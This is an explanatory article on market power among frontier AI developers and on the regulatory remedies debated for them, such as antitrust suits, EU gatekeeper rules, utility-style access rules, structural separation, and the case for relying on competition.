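# Market dominance and regulatory remedies for frontier AI developers

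## What dominance and remedies mean, and who the frontier developers are

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. Few companies can afford to do this. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a dataset on AI computing from the research group Epoch AI, covers five: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which is SpaceX's AI division. Several also own, or have signed very large contracts with, businesses that design chips, run data centers and sell finished software. Since about 2023, regulators, judges and legal scholars have argued over whether these companies are dominant or soon will be, and what governments should do if so.

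Market power is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, for a sustained time. Almost every seller has some. Dominance means market power that is both substantial and lasting, and American courts use the term "monopoly power" for much the same thing. Market power depends on how easily customers can switch to something as good, not on the company's size, so a small firm can have more of it than a company worth a trillion dollars.

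### The supply chain

The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. In their example, ChatGPT is the application. It calls on a model (GPT-4, when they wrote) that runs in Microsoft's Azure cloud, on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes.

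Nvidia leads the chip layer, with 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei supply most of the rest. Manufacturing is more concentrated than design, since TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and its rivals, and Narechania and Sitaraman found that only the Dutch firm ASML provides the photolithography machines for the smallest chips.

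Cloud companies rent out computing power in their data centers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest, followed by Oracle and newer specialists such as CoreWeave. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that SpaceX launched cloud services in 2026 and was among the ten largest providers by the third quarter.

The five frontier developers compete at the model layer. They sell access mostly through an application programming interface, which lets another company's software send requests to a model without having a copy of it. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, often from a hosting site such as Hugging Face, and run. Applications are the products the public sees, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app, Anthropic's Claude, the coding tool Cursor and thousands of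 smaller ones.

Hardly any of the leading firms stays in one layer.

| Company | Chips | Cloud | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Google Cloud | Gemini | Gemini app, Search |
| Amazon | Trainium | AWS | stake in Anthropic | Alexa, shopping |
| Microsoft | Maia | Azure | stake in OpenAI | Copilot, Office |
| SpaceX | – | rents out spare capacity | Grok | Cursor |
| OpenAI | Jalapeno, a joint project with Broadcom | small platform business | GPT | ChatGPT |
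| Anthropic | leases from Broadcom | small platform business | Claude | Claude apps |
| Meta | joint projects with Broadcom | large fleet, much of it for its own use | Meta's own models | Meta AI, WhatsApp |
| Nvidia | GPUs | – | deal to buy Hugging Face | – |

Google is the clearest case of a company present at every level. TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* (2026) describes how SpaceX reached the top layer in June 2026 through its $60 billion all-stock acquisition of Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. OpenAI and Anthropic have been moving down toward hardware. The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO's Big Winner* puts Anthropic's five-year equipment leases with the chip designer Broadcom at $161 billion.

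OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. By its count, five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of the cloud companies also own stakes in the developers they supply. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic since 2023, a stake that an April 2026 filing valued at roughly $74 billion. It also reported that Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade. Google competes with Anthropic and OpenAI in models but also supplies both. One analyst's estimates, reported in Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?*, put the two companies' combined demand at about 26 million Google chips across 2028 and 2029. Google's parent company also reportedly holds about 9.9%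 of Anthropic.

These ties are mixed evidence. A supplier that owns part of one developer has a reason to favor it over another, but a developer with three or four suppliers bidding for its business is not clearly dependent on any one of them.

### What the law forbids

Neither American nor European law forbids a company to be large, or even to be the only seller in its market. The main US antitrust statute is the Sherman Act (1890). Section 2 makes it a felony to "monopolize, or attempt to monopolize" any part of interstate or foreign trade, but the government nearly always brings these cases as civil suits, seeking a court order instead of a prison term.

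Congress left "monopolize" undefined, and the Supreme Court supplied the test in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966). A plaintiff must prove that the firm has monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept that power willfully, rather than through a better product, business skill or luck. To decide whether the firm acted willfully, judges look for exclusionary conduct, which shuts rivals out by means other than serving customers better. They usually follow the steps that a federal appeals court set out in the 2001 Microsoft case. The plaintiff shows harm to competition, the firm answers with a legitimate business reason, and the plaintiff must then rebut that reason or show that the harm outweighs it. Charging high prices is not illegal by itself. A firm without monopoly power can still be liable for attempted monopolization if it used anticompetitive means, intended to monopolize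 and had a dangerous probability of succeeding.

Whether a company is dominant depends on how its market is defined. The US government lost its case against Meta at trial in November 2025 because the judge counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors. Any suit against an AI developer would raise the same dispute. A market limited to frontier models has about five sellers, while one that includes open-weight models and search engines has many more.

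Section 1 of the Sherman Act addresses collusion by outlawing contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so it takes at least two parties to break it. Courts condemn price-fixing among rivals outright and judge most other agreements by their effects. Firms may legally watch and match each other's prices if they have no agreement to do so. Software has made that distinction less clear. The federal government sued RealPage over algorithms that recommend prices to landlords and settled the case in November 2025, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Section 1 also matters for AI developers because a pact among them to delay or limit their models would be an agreement among competitors.

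In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements, and Article 102 forbids abuse of a dominant position. The EU's Court of Justice defined dominance in *United Brands* (1978) as economic strength that lets a firm behave to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors, customers and consumers. Dominance is lawful, but it brings duties that smaller firms do not have. EU law reaches further than American law in two respects. The Court presumes dominance from a lasting market share of 50%, while American judges rarely find monopoly power below about half and are more comfortable finding it well above that. Article 102 also lists unfair prices as an abuse, so a dominant firm can break EU law by exploiting its customers without excluding competitors. In June 2026, the European Commission, which enforces these rules, ordered Meta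 to readmit rival AI assistants to WhatsApp while it investigates.

### Rules set in advance

All these laws work after the fact, one case at a time. The US government sued Google over its search business in 2020, obtained a remedies order in September 2025, and in mid-2026 was still contesting appeals. The EU adopted the Digital Markets Act in 2022 to avoid such delays. It puts standing obligations on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers, without requiring the Commission to prove an abuse first.

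The European Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has annual EU turnover of €7.5 billion or a market value of €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. It can also designate a company that falls below those thresholds. In June 2026 it took the preliminary view that it should designate AWS and Azure this way, according to *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). It cited high switching costs and a long-held lead, and found that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor in how customers choose a cloud.

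Designation would give Amazon and Microsoft six months to meet requirements on interoperability (letting rival products work with theirs), customer lock-in and self-preferencing (a platform favoring its own products over those of rivals that depend on it). By late 2026, the Commission had used the Act to fine Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million and Google €890 million, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* (2026). Amazon says the European cloud market is already competitive. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* (2026) cites a Reuters story that a final decision was weeks away.

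The Act does not list AI models or chatbots among the services it covers. In its first review of the law, in April 2026, the Commission left open whether to add them, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). The EU has designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, a separate law that addresses illegal content, the protection of minors and similar risks, not competition (Business Standard, *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, 2026).

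### Remedies, and two meanings of "licensing"

When a court or agency finds a violation, or expects a merger to cause harm, it has to decide what to order.

Compulsory licensing requires a firm to let others use its patents, data or technology on set terms. The judge in the Google search case ordered Google to share data with qualified rivals, and Wilson Sonsini notes that the recipients include generative AI firms.

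Divestiture, or a structural remedy, makes a firm sell or spin off part of its business. In May 2026, Britain's competition authority let the picture agencies Getty Images and Shutterstock merge on condition that they sell Shutterstock's editorial business. A sale needs little supervision afterward, but it is hard to reverse if it turns out badly.

A conduct remedy, also called a behavioral remedy, leaves the firm whole and forbids or requires certain behavior. Someone has to check for years that the firm complies. According to Goodwin, Boeing's settlement with US regulators over its purchase of the parts maker Spirit AeroSystems paired a divestiture with a commitment to keep supplying Boeing's rivals. Any of these remedies can appear in a consent decree, which is a settlement of a government lawsuit that a court enforces as an order.

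"Licensing" has two nearly opposite meanings in debates about AI. Compulsory licensing gives a newcomer something the leader already has. An operating license is government permission that a firm must hold before it may build or sell a product. In the United States, nuclear reactors need one, and new drugs need a similar approval. This requirement adds a hurdle that established companies with large legal and testing departments will usually clear more easily than a start-up. So a person who calls for "licensing frontier AI" may want to weaken the leaders' position, or may be proposing something that would strengthen it.

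### Why people compare AI with railways and telephones

A network industry reaches its customers through a shared system such as telephone lines or railway track. The system is expensive to build, but carrying one more call costs almost nothing, so one network can often serve a region more cheaply than two. Economists call this a natural monopoly. Governments have commonly allowed such monopolies to remain and regulated their prices and terms of access.

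A bottleneck is an input or a route to customers that rivals need and cannot practically duplicate. Lawyers sometimes call it an essential facility. Around 1900 a group of railroads controlled the bridges and terminals by which trains crossed the Mississippi at St. Louis, and in 1912 the U.S. Supreme Court required them to admit other railroads on equal terms. Some lower American courts have required monopolists to share an essential facility where rivals could not reasonably duplicate it and sharing was feasible. But the Supreme Court said in 2004 that it had never recognized the essential facilities doctrine, and it declined to adopt or reject it.

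Narechania and Sitaraman argue that AI has the same economic structure. Developers spend a huge amount on training a model before the first sale, and a few suppliers control the chips and clouds on which every model depends. The comparison is stronger for chips and clouds than for the models themselves. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the computing OpenAI used in 2025 went to answering users rather than to research and training, so an extra customer costs far more to serve than an extra telephone call did. Customers can also try a competitor's model without having a second wire run to the house. The Commission's WhatsApp order rests on a different bottleneck, the messaging app through which an assistant reaches its users.

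### Three views

Narechania and Sitaraman are among those who would regulate the concentrated layers like utilities, requiring equal access and, where needed, the separation of one layer from another. They expect rules set in advance to work better than lawsuits.

Opponents of that program would leave AI markets to competition and use ordinary antitrust law only if needed. Andrew Ferguson, who later became chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, took this position in a January 2025 dissent, warning against "headlong regulation" of AI and favoring judging each case on its facts.

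The remaining camp worries less about prices than about dangerous models and a race to build them. Its members would require an operating license for the most capable systems. They would also let the leading developers agree on limits, though section 1 of the Sherman Act is an obstacle to such agreements.

People disagree first about whether any company in this industry has lasting power. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic research body, has found support for both answers. Developers have repeatedly taken the technical lead from one another while prices fell, but chips, computing and skilled staff remain in few hands and vertical integration is growing. People also disagree about when regulators should act. In *AI Antitrust*, Bologa (2026) describes "hawks" who believe that regulators waited too long with the internet and "doves" who fear that scrutiny now would slow innovation and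 adoption. Those who fear the technology itself ask whether a few closely watched developers would be safer than many. The data-sharing order against Google and the WhatsApp order against Meta both rest on power in older markets, search and messaging, rather than in AI models. So every camp has to decide how well past cases involving telegraph, telephone and software companies predict how OpenAI or Google would respond to a remedy aimed at its models.

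## The case for regulating AI developers like utilities or splitting them up

The argument for treating AI companies as utilities starts with cost. Narechania and Sitaraman made the fullest version in 2024, and think tanks and advocacy groups have since turned parts of it into concrete proposals. They all expect a few firms to control what everyone else needs to build with AI, but they disagree about what to do with a firm that sells access to a shared system and also competes with its customers.

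### Why each layer concentrates

Each new generation of chips costs more to make, so fewer firms can afford to continue. ASML's photolithography machines sell for up to $200 million each. Narechania and Sitaraman found that only Samsung could make chips comparable to TSMC's smallest and most powerful ones.

In cloud computing, data centers are expensive, and customers find it hard to switch providers. They have to rewrite software, hire people who know the new provider's tools, and often pay "egress fees" to take their data out. Some businesses have said that a 20% discount would not make them switch. A cloud provider also becomes more attractive as it grows, because more developers learn its tools and write software for it.

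One argument for these remedies is that perhaps only one or a few models will survive for each kind of task, such as writing text or generating images. The argument rests on two claims. The developer with the most customers can spread the high cost of training the furthest, and a model that keeps learning from its users' requests improves faster than a newcomer's model, which brings in still more users.

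The case is weakest on whether any one developer can keep its lead in models. After the Chinese company DeepSeek matched American models with a fraction of the resources, Sitaraman acknowledged in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that the model layer was more competitive than chips or cloud. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, cite figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, in which OpenAI's share of business spending on model access fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's reached 40%. ChatGPT had far more users than Claude throughout, so having more users to learn from did not protect OpenAI's lead. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together still took 88% of the spending.

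Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a changing leader may be as harmful as a permanent one. They describe a "serial monopoly", in which each developer has monopoly power for the months when its model is the best. They add that one developer's lead could last if models learn to improve themselves. But they give no example of a leader raising its prices during its months in the lead. Their main evidence is that Anthropic cut off access in 2025 for Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy.

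Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open-weight models would solve the problem of market dominance, partly because anyone who runs a free model at scale still depends on the same chips and clouds. Some licenses also restrict use, such as Meta's for Llama 3.1, which requires the company's approval for any application with more than 700 million users. In his speech *From open internet to open intelligence* (Brookings, 2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, cites research that closed models take about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open ones are often cheaper and increasingly comparable. Wheeler attributes this to switching costs, but the figures could also mean that customers think the closed models are better.

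### What they expect concentration to do

Some of the expected harm is ordinary overcharging. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated in 2021 that the fifty largest public software companies could gain about $100 billion in market value by running their own data centers instead of renting from cloud companies.

The larger worry is a firm that owns two neighboring layers. OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, a legal software company that uses OpenAI's models, and Ramzanali and Rajan point out that no law prevents OpenAI from favoring Harvey over other legal start-ups. A developer can also see which applications succeed on its model and build its own versions. Narechania and Sitaraman cite economists who have modeled how this can create a "kill zone," where investors stop funding start-ups close to a dominant platform's business.

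So far there is little sign of a kill zone, in which fear of dominant firms' power keeps investors from funding start-ups. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) report in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that nine out of ten companies in the summer 2025 class of the start-up program Y Combinator were built around AI from the beginning, and that nearly all depended on the three leading developers. Ramzanali and Wheeler cite this as evidence of dependence, but it also shows that the developers' power had not yet deterred investors.

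Some of the harms would not appear in prices. If hospitals relied on a single diagnostic model with a hidden flaw, they would all make the same mistake. A very rich firm can also lobby against rules that most voters want. For these reasons, Narechania and Sitaraman would want to act even if AI services were cheap.

### Why they would not wait for lawsuits

American courts have made several of the relevant antitrust claims hard to win. Since 1993, a plaintiff who alleges predatory pricing (selling below cost to drive out a competitor) has had to show that the seller could probably recover its losses later. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a complaint by internet providers that bought wholesale lines from AT&T. They said AT&T charged them so much, and its own retail customers so little, that they could not compete. The Court held that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell them the lines on better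 terms, because it had no such duty to sell to them at all. A start-up that buys access to a model from a developer with a competing application would be in much the same position. It might also choose not to sue, since it needs the developer's goodwill.

Narechania and Sitaraman also appeal to the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, regulators know too little to act with confidence. By the time they know enough, the industry is powerful enough to stop them. In response to critics who say AI changes too fast to regulate, Narechania and Sitaraman argue that ownership of chips, clouds and models changes slowly, although the models themselves change quickly.

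The chip market partly tests that claim. Narechania and Sitaraman cited 2023 estimates that Nvidia held 80 to 95% of the market for AI graphics chips. Epoch AI's 2026 figure of 62.5% measures computing power shipped, so the two are not strictly comparable, but Nvidia's lead seems to have narrowed. Much of the competition came from Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own clouds. Narechania and Sitaraman had seen early signs of this shift from a single dominant supplier toward several integrated ones, and warned that it could also shut out newcomers.

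### The tools they would borrow

Structural separation limits the kinds of business a firm may own. With one exception, the Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads from carrying goods that came from companies in which they had a stake, so they would have no reason to favor their own shipments. Narechania and Sitaraman would similarly separate cloud computing from models and applications. A cloud company would then sell computing power to everyone, as an electric company sells electricity.

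*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) is a plan for what Congress should do if AI investment collapses. One chapter calls for "a Glass-Steagall for AI", after the 1933 law that split commercial from investment banking. According to The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*, the proposal would separate AI software development from data centers but let the separated businesses trade with each other. Ramzanali proposes this partly because he thinks companies that own both could accelerate a crash.

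Nondiscrimination rules let a firm stay in both businesses but require it to treat outside customers as it treats its own divisions. Telephone companies and railroads had to publish their prices, called tariffs, and charge everyone those prices. Regulators sometimes also set the prices, at a level meant to give investors a reasonable return. For AI, Narechania and Sitaraman emphasize uniform public prices more than government-set prices.

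Interoperability rules have a precedent in telephone regulation. American telephone companies had to connect their networks, so a small company's customers could call everyone else's. They also had to let customers keep their numbers when they switched companies. A common application programming interface could similarly let a software company replace one AI developer's model with another's without rewriting its product. A more ambitious idea is to make competitors train a shared model through federated learning, in which each keeps its own data.

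Ramzanali lists market entry requirements and price regulation among the traditional options in utility law. For AI models, he suggests starting with nondiscrimination and interoperability rules instead. Cloud providers would face additional rules, including customer identity checks and limits on foreign ownership. A new federal agency would enforce the rules.

Governments could also compete directly. Narechania and Sitaraman favor a publicly run cloud that would give researchers and start-ups an alternative to private providers, and Ramzanali would build one from data centers left idle by a crash. Government stakes in AI companies are a separate proposal, which the Open Markets Institute's *Public Equity in AI?* (2026) calls unworkable.

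### Access rules or a breakup

Ramzanali and Wheeler propose regulating AI developers without breaking them up. Anthropic could still sell its own coding tool, and Google could still put its models into Gmail. To keep developers from using their control of a model against customers that compete with them, the proposal would ban unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality. It would also stop developers from using customers' data to copy those customers' products.

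Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a statute for AI developers whose central sentence follows the part of the Communications Act of 1934 that forbids unjust discrimination by communications carriers. A developer would have to treat "similarly situated" customers alike, including its own subsidiaries and the companies it has invested in. It could not charge customers for switching to another model, bundle its model with unnecessary products, or favor its affiliates when computing capacity is scarce. It could still sell faster service at a higher price and block fraud or security threats.

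The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* goes much further. It lists several forms that separation could take:

- keeping cloud companies out of the market for models
- making the large technology companies sell their cloud businesses
- keeping model developers out of other AI markets
- stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers

These remedies would affect different companies. Separating clouds from models would mainly affect Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It would barely change OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing, and might help them because Gemini's developer would lose its claim on Google's data centers. Keeping model developers out of other AI markets could force OpenAI to choose between selling its models and running ChatGPT.

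The case for separation is that access rules are hard to enforce. Narechania and Sitaraman say that nondiscrimination rules may be "second-best" for this reason. A regulator has to find out whether a competitor's requests ran slower and whether the company had a good reason. Customers who know about discrimination may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on. With separation, the regulator only has to check whether the company owns a prohibited business.

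Enforcement is even harder in AI because developers are often short of computing power, so one that limits a competitor's access can plausibly say it had no capacity to spare. To enforce the draft statute's ban on favoring affiliates in a shortage, an inspector would have to reconstruct how the company allocated its computing power on a particular day.

Separation has drawbacks too. Chips and clouds may work better when one company designs both, and Narechania and Sitaraman would not separate them for now. A separated firm can still overcharge or favor some customers over others, so they would combine separation with access rules. Ramzanali's position also varies by layer. He would let model developers keep their applications, subject to access rules, but would separate AI software from data centers. His 2025 plan for cloud computing also includes structural separation, according to the Vanderbilt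 Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which lists the group's papers.

The Open Markets Institute has lately focused on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as shopping for a user. Amazon has sued the start-up Perplexity over Comet, a browser with a shopping agent, and says Comet puts users' data at risk. The institute's *Amazon Seeks to Police Emerging AI Agent Market* (2026) proposes that a neutral body set security standards, so that a platform cannot use safety as an excuse to exclude competitors, and that agents' makers follow the same rules as the platforms. The institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* adds that an agent should either act for its user or make clear that it acts for a company. According to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*, the French competition authority found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already held over 84% of the global AI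 agent sector in May 2026.

### Could utility status protect the leaders?

The history of utilities suggests that regulation can protect a dominant company from competition, which is a serious objection to this approach. A regulator that controls entry can keep competitors out, and one that guarantees a company a reasonable return removes much of its risk of being overtaken. The Bell telephone monopoly lasted for decades under regulation. Compliance also costs a small company proportionately more than a large one. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that badly designed rules could raise barriers to entry. Their warning about lobbying strengthens the objection, since a company strong enough to block a law may also be strong enough to influence the agency that enforces it.

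Supporters respond by favoring remedies that make entry easier. Connecting telephone networks and letting customers keep their numbers, for example, helped new companies without requiring anyone to get permission to start one. Separation also leaves less to an agency's judgment, so a regulator friendly to the dominant firm has less room to favor it. Supporters also argue that internet services grew partly because rules kept the owners of the lines from controlling them. They think lawmakers should weigh the damage from a bad rule against the damage from letting a dominant firm become entrenched.

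That reply works well for interoperability and less well for some of the other proposals. The statute Ramzanali and Rajan drafted covers anyone of any size who offers a foundation model across state lines or abroad, so a new developer would have the same duties as OpenAI. New firms often win their first big customers with special discounts, which the draft would make legally risky. It would also require developers to publish every price and discount, which could help a few large sellers match one another's prices without any agreement. Developers already publish their standard prices, so the main change would be to the private deals that large customers negotiate. A size threshold based on revenue or market share would fix much of this.

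### What should happen if governments do nothing

The camp's warnings imply testable predictions. Most come from the practices that Ramzanali and Rajan expect. The Open Markets Institute predicts that service will worsen once a firm is dominant, and Wheeler, in a speech for Brookings, predicts that companies that grew through openness will close their systems once they lead.

| If left alone, developers will | Evidence for | Evidence against |
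|---|---|---|
| favor their own applications | outside customers get new models later, slower or on worse terms | outside customers get the same models and terms |
| cut off customers that become competitors | refusals that follow a customer's move into a competing business | competitors keep access, even when computing is scarce |
| copy or buy successful applications | investment in similar start-ups falls | independent applications keep growing and raising money |
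| make switching harder | exit fees, exclusive contracts, forced bundles | customers use several models and move cheaply between them |
| worsen their terms once a lead is secure | higher prices or lower quality for the same work | prices keep falling under a stable leader |
| close systems they once kept open | fewer open-weight releases, tighter limits on access | leaders keep releasing competitive open models |

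These tests are not equally informative. Firms in competitive markets often buy start-ups and copy popular features, and a firm without market power may refuse to supply a competitor. Customers accepting worse terms because they have no alternative would be much stronger evidence of market power. That test seems to require a developer with a secure lead, but the "serial monopoly" argument allows an earlier test. If that argument is right, prices should rise or access should tighten in the months after a developer releases the best model, and terms should improve when a competitor catches up.

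## The case for leaving AI markets to competition

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, treats frequent changes of leader as evidence that no firm has lasting power, whereas Ramzanali and Rajan treat them as a series of short monopolies. People who share Barnett's view object to remedies that governments impose before anyone has shown harm. In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) compares competition regulators to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed.

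Barnett lists more than a dozen steps that American, British and European authorities took on AI between late 2023 and 2025. Wilson Sonsini reports that by January 2026 these authorities had challenged none of the AI investments and partnerships they examined. But most of the European agencies lacked jurisdiction, so their inaction does not show that the deals were harmless.

### Why a large share may be brief

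In 1942 the economist Joseph Schumpeter popularized the idea that in industries where technology changes quickly, the most important competition comes from new products that make old ones obsolete. Firms compete for a whole market instead of for sales within it. The winner may hold a very large share and earn high profits, but those profits reward the risk it took and attract the challenger that will replace it, so its current share is a poor guide to who will lead in five years.

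Barnett (2023), in *Fragile Giants*, applies this idea to social networks. In the mid-2000s some commentators called MySpace a natural monopoly, and News Corporation bought it for $580 million. Facebook overtook it by 2008, and News Corporation sold it for $35 million in 2011. Nokia's mobile operating system fell from 37% of the market in early 2009 to 4% in early 2014, after Google released Android.

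Barnett argues that a platform has lasting power only if three conditions hold together:

- The service becomes more useful as more people join, which economists call a network effect.
- Customers find it hard to switch or to use several services at once.
- The product is so uniform that a rival cannot win over a group of users with something different.

Barnett thinks platforms usually meet only the first condition. *Fragile Giants* is a short version of Barnett's *Illusions of Dominance* (2024), which tests the claim on food delivery and cloud computing. The 2026 article extends it to AI. Barnett argues that cloud customers anticipate the risk of lock-in and spread their work among several providers. A provider that exploited its existing customers would also scare away new ones, when much of the potential business had not yet moved to the cloud. This deterrent weakens as the market matures,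 and the European Commission took the opposite view of AWS and Azure in June 2026.

The historical examples are also selective. Apple and Google, which displaced Nokia and BlackBerry, have shared the smartphone market ever since. Windows has led on desktop computers since the 1990s. Barnett also argued that Meta's loss of more than two-thirds of its stock market value during 2022 was hard to reconcile with a secure monopoly, but the shares nearly tripled in 2023. The examples do show that leaders often fall when the underlying technology changes, but a leader can be safe for a long time between such changes.

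### Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers

Regulators worry that a company such as Microsoft will use its power in cloud computing or office software to take over the market for AI models. Barnett answers with an argument that Chicago school antitrust scholars developed from the 1950s. Suppose one company has a monopoly on shoemaking machines and makes its customers buy leather from it too. Shoemakers care about the combined cost, so if the company already charges the most profitable price for its machines, adding a markup on leather makes the total too high and reduces its sales. It cannot collect the same monopoly profit twice, so it probably has another reason for the bundle, such as protecting quality.

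Barnett accepts, as an exception, that a bundle can shut out an equally efficient rival by forcing it to enter two markets at once. The US government made this case against Microsoft, which gave its browser away with Windows and used restrictive contracts to keep the rival browser Netscape from reaching users.

Barnett finds nothing similar in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft committed about $13 billion but received no voting rights. OpenAI at first had to use Microsoft's cloud exclusively, but in January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal instead, which it gave up in October. OpenAI also licensed ChatGPT to Apple and reportedly undercut Microsoft's prices for AI software. Barnett interprets Microsoft's investments in other model developers, including Mistral and Inflection, as hedging.

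Barnett also considers what would have happened without the deal. The economist Harold Demsetz used the term "nirvana fallacy" for comparing a real market with an ideal one instead of with the available alternatives. Barnett thinks the alternative here might have been no OpenAI at all, because venture capitalists may be unwilling to fund such expensive and risky models. If regulators obstructed these partnerships, only the largest technology companies could afford to build models.

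The contracts show that Microsoft failed to lock up OpenAI, but not that competition alone was responsible. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while American, British and EU regulators were asking about the partnership. The regulatory scrutiny that Barnett criticizes may have contributed to the freedom for OpenAI that Barnett attributes to the market.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

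A regulator with reasonable worries can still ban something harmless or permit something harmful. In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), Frank Easterbrook, a Chicago law professor who later became a federal judge, argued that the law should minimize the combined cost of these two mistakes and of the legal system itself.

Easterbrook thought that courts usually do more harm by banning useful practices than by allowing harmful ones. A court that bans a useful practice sets a precedent that binds other firms for years. If it wrongly lets a monopolist overcharge, the high price attracts rivals, who bring it down. Easterbrook (1981) had already called monopoly power "self-correcting" in most cases. McChesney (2010) explains in *Easterbrook on Errors* that the argument extends to cartels, because each member gains by cheating on the others.

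The argument is especially strong where firms are innovating. According to *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust*, economists have tended to explain new business practices as monopoly at first and to recognize their benefits only later. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, adds that wrongful bans do unusual harm in such markets because they may keep new products from ever appearing. Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, was writing about joint projects between rivals, but the point also applies to a remedy against a single firm.

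In a hypothetical case, a regulator thinks a practice is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. If it is harmful and the regulator allows it, customers lose $1 billion a year until a new rival arrives. If it is harmless and the regulator bans it, the ban lasts ten years and costs customers $500 million a year in lost improvements.

| A rival would arrive after | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of a ban |
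|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 10 years | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The regulator should wait if a rival is three years away but act if it is ten years away. *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis* (Baker, 2015) argues that conservatives wrongly assume that entry corrects markets, that cartels are unstable, and that monopolies innovate.

The case for waiting fails most clearly when the practice itself keeps rivals out. It also fails when newcomers need something that takes years to build, such as a chip factory, or when the leader can buy each promising challenger. A mistaken remedy does less damage if it expires after a few years than if it splits a company. *Ecosystems, Errors & Numerator Bias* (2024) argues that courts may also miss harm by examining one market at a time when a company's power spans several connected markets.

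The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, contrasts fifty years of American innovation under case-by-case enforcement with Europe's growing lag under stricter rules. The comparison is weak evidence about antitrust, since the two economies differ in many other ways, including their capital markets and languages.

### How quickly rivals arrived in AI

In March 2024, Anselm Küsters and Matthias Kullas of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, expected a few developers to take most of the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, because training was expensive, larger developers had lower costs, experts were scarce, and OpenAI's GPT-4 led the rankings. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (2026), they concluded that the market had become much more competitive than they had expected.

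Different developers led in different uses, Anthropic in coding and Google in handling long documents and images. DeepSeek had shown that clever design could partly replace computing power. Open-weight models had nearly caught up with closed ones on some tests. Small firms could build on free software such as Meta's PyTorch and rent chips they could not afford to buy.

But Küsters and Kullas want governments to intervene. They still regard computing power as the worst bottleneck, and they have grown more concerned about applications. Like Wheeler, they note that customers preferred closed models even where open ones were better. They also cite research in which customers stayed with the first model that solved their problem. Because antitrust investigations usually take three to five years, Küsters and Kullas propose monthly market reviews and faster examination of AI partnerships.

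Küsters and Kullas also address an objection drawn from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who described competition as a way of discovering things that no regulator could know in advance. They reply that discovery requires open entry, and that model developers could compete only because several firms could still obtain computing power, data and staff. However, their own experience gives Hayek some support. Although both are well-informed specialists, their forecast for the model market proved wrong within two years, and rules based on it would have targeted the wrong problem.

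The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), which supported Barnett's research on platforms, makes a similar case about AI assistants and agents. Its 2026 white paper, *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, mainly argues that AI differs from older platforms. One person gains little when another joins the same chatbot, and the large companies' stores of data did not stop OpenAI from overtaking them. ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic then fell from about 86% to 65% by January 2026, as Google's Gemini grew. Meta's assistant had less than 1%, although Meta had built it into WhatsApp.

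ICLE concludes that trailing companies often challenge the leader by building an assistant into a popular product. The judge in the Google search case reasoned similarly when he refused to stop Google from favoring Gemini in its Chrome browser, because Google's competitors promote their own AI in the same way. ICLE also warns that the Digital Markets Act could restrict Google's assistant while leaving ChatGPT unrestricted.

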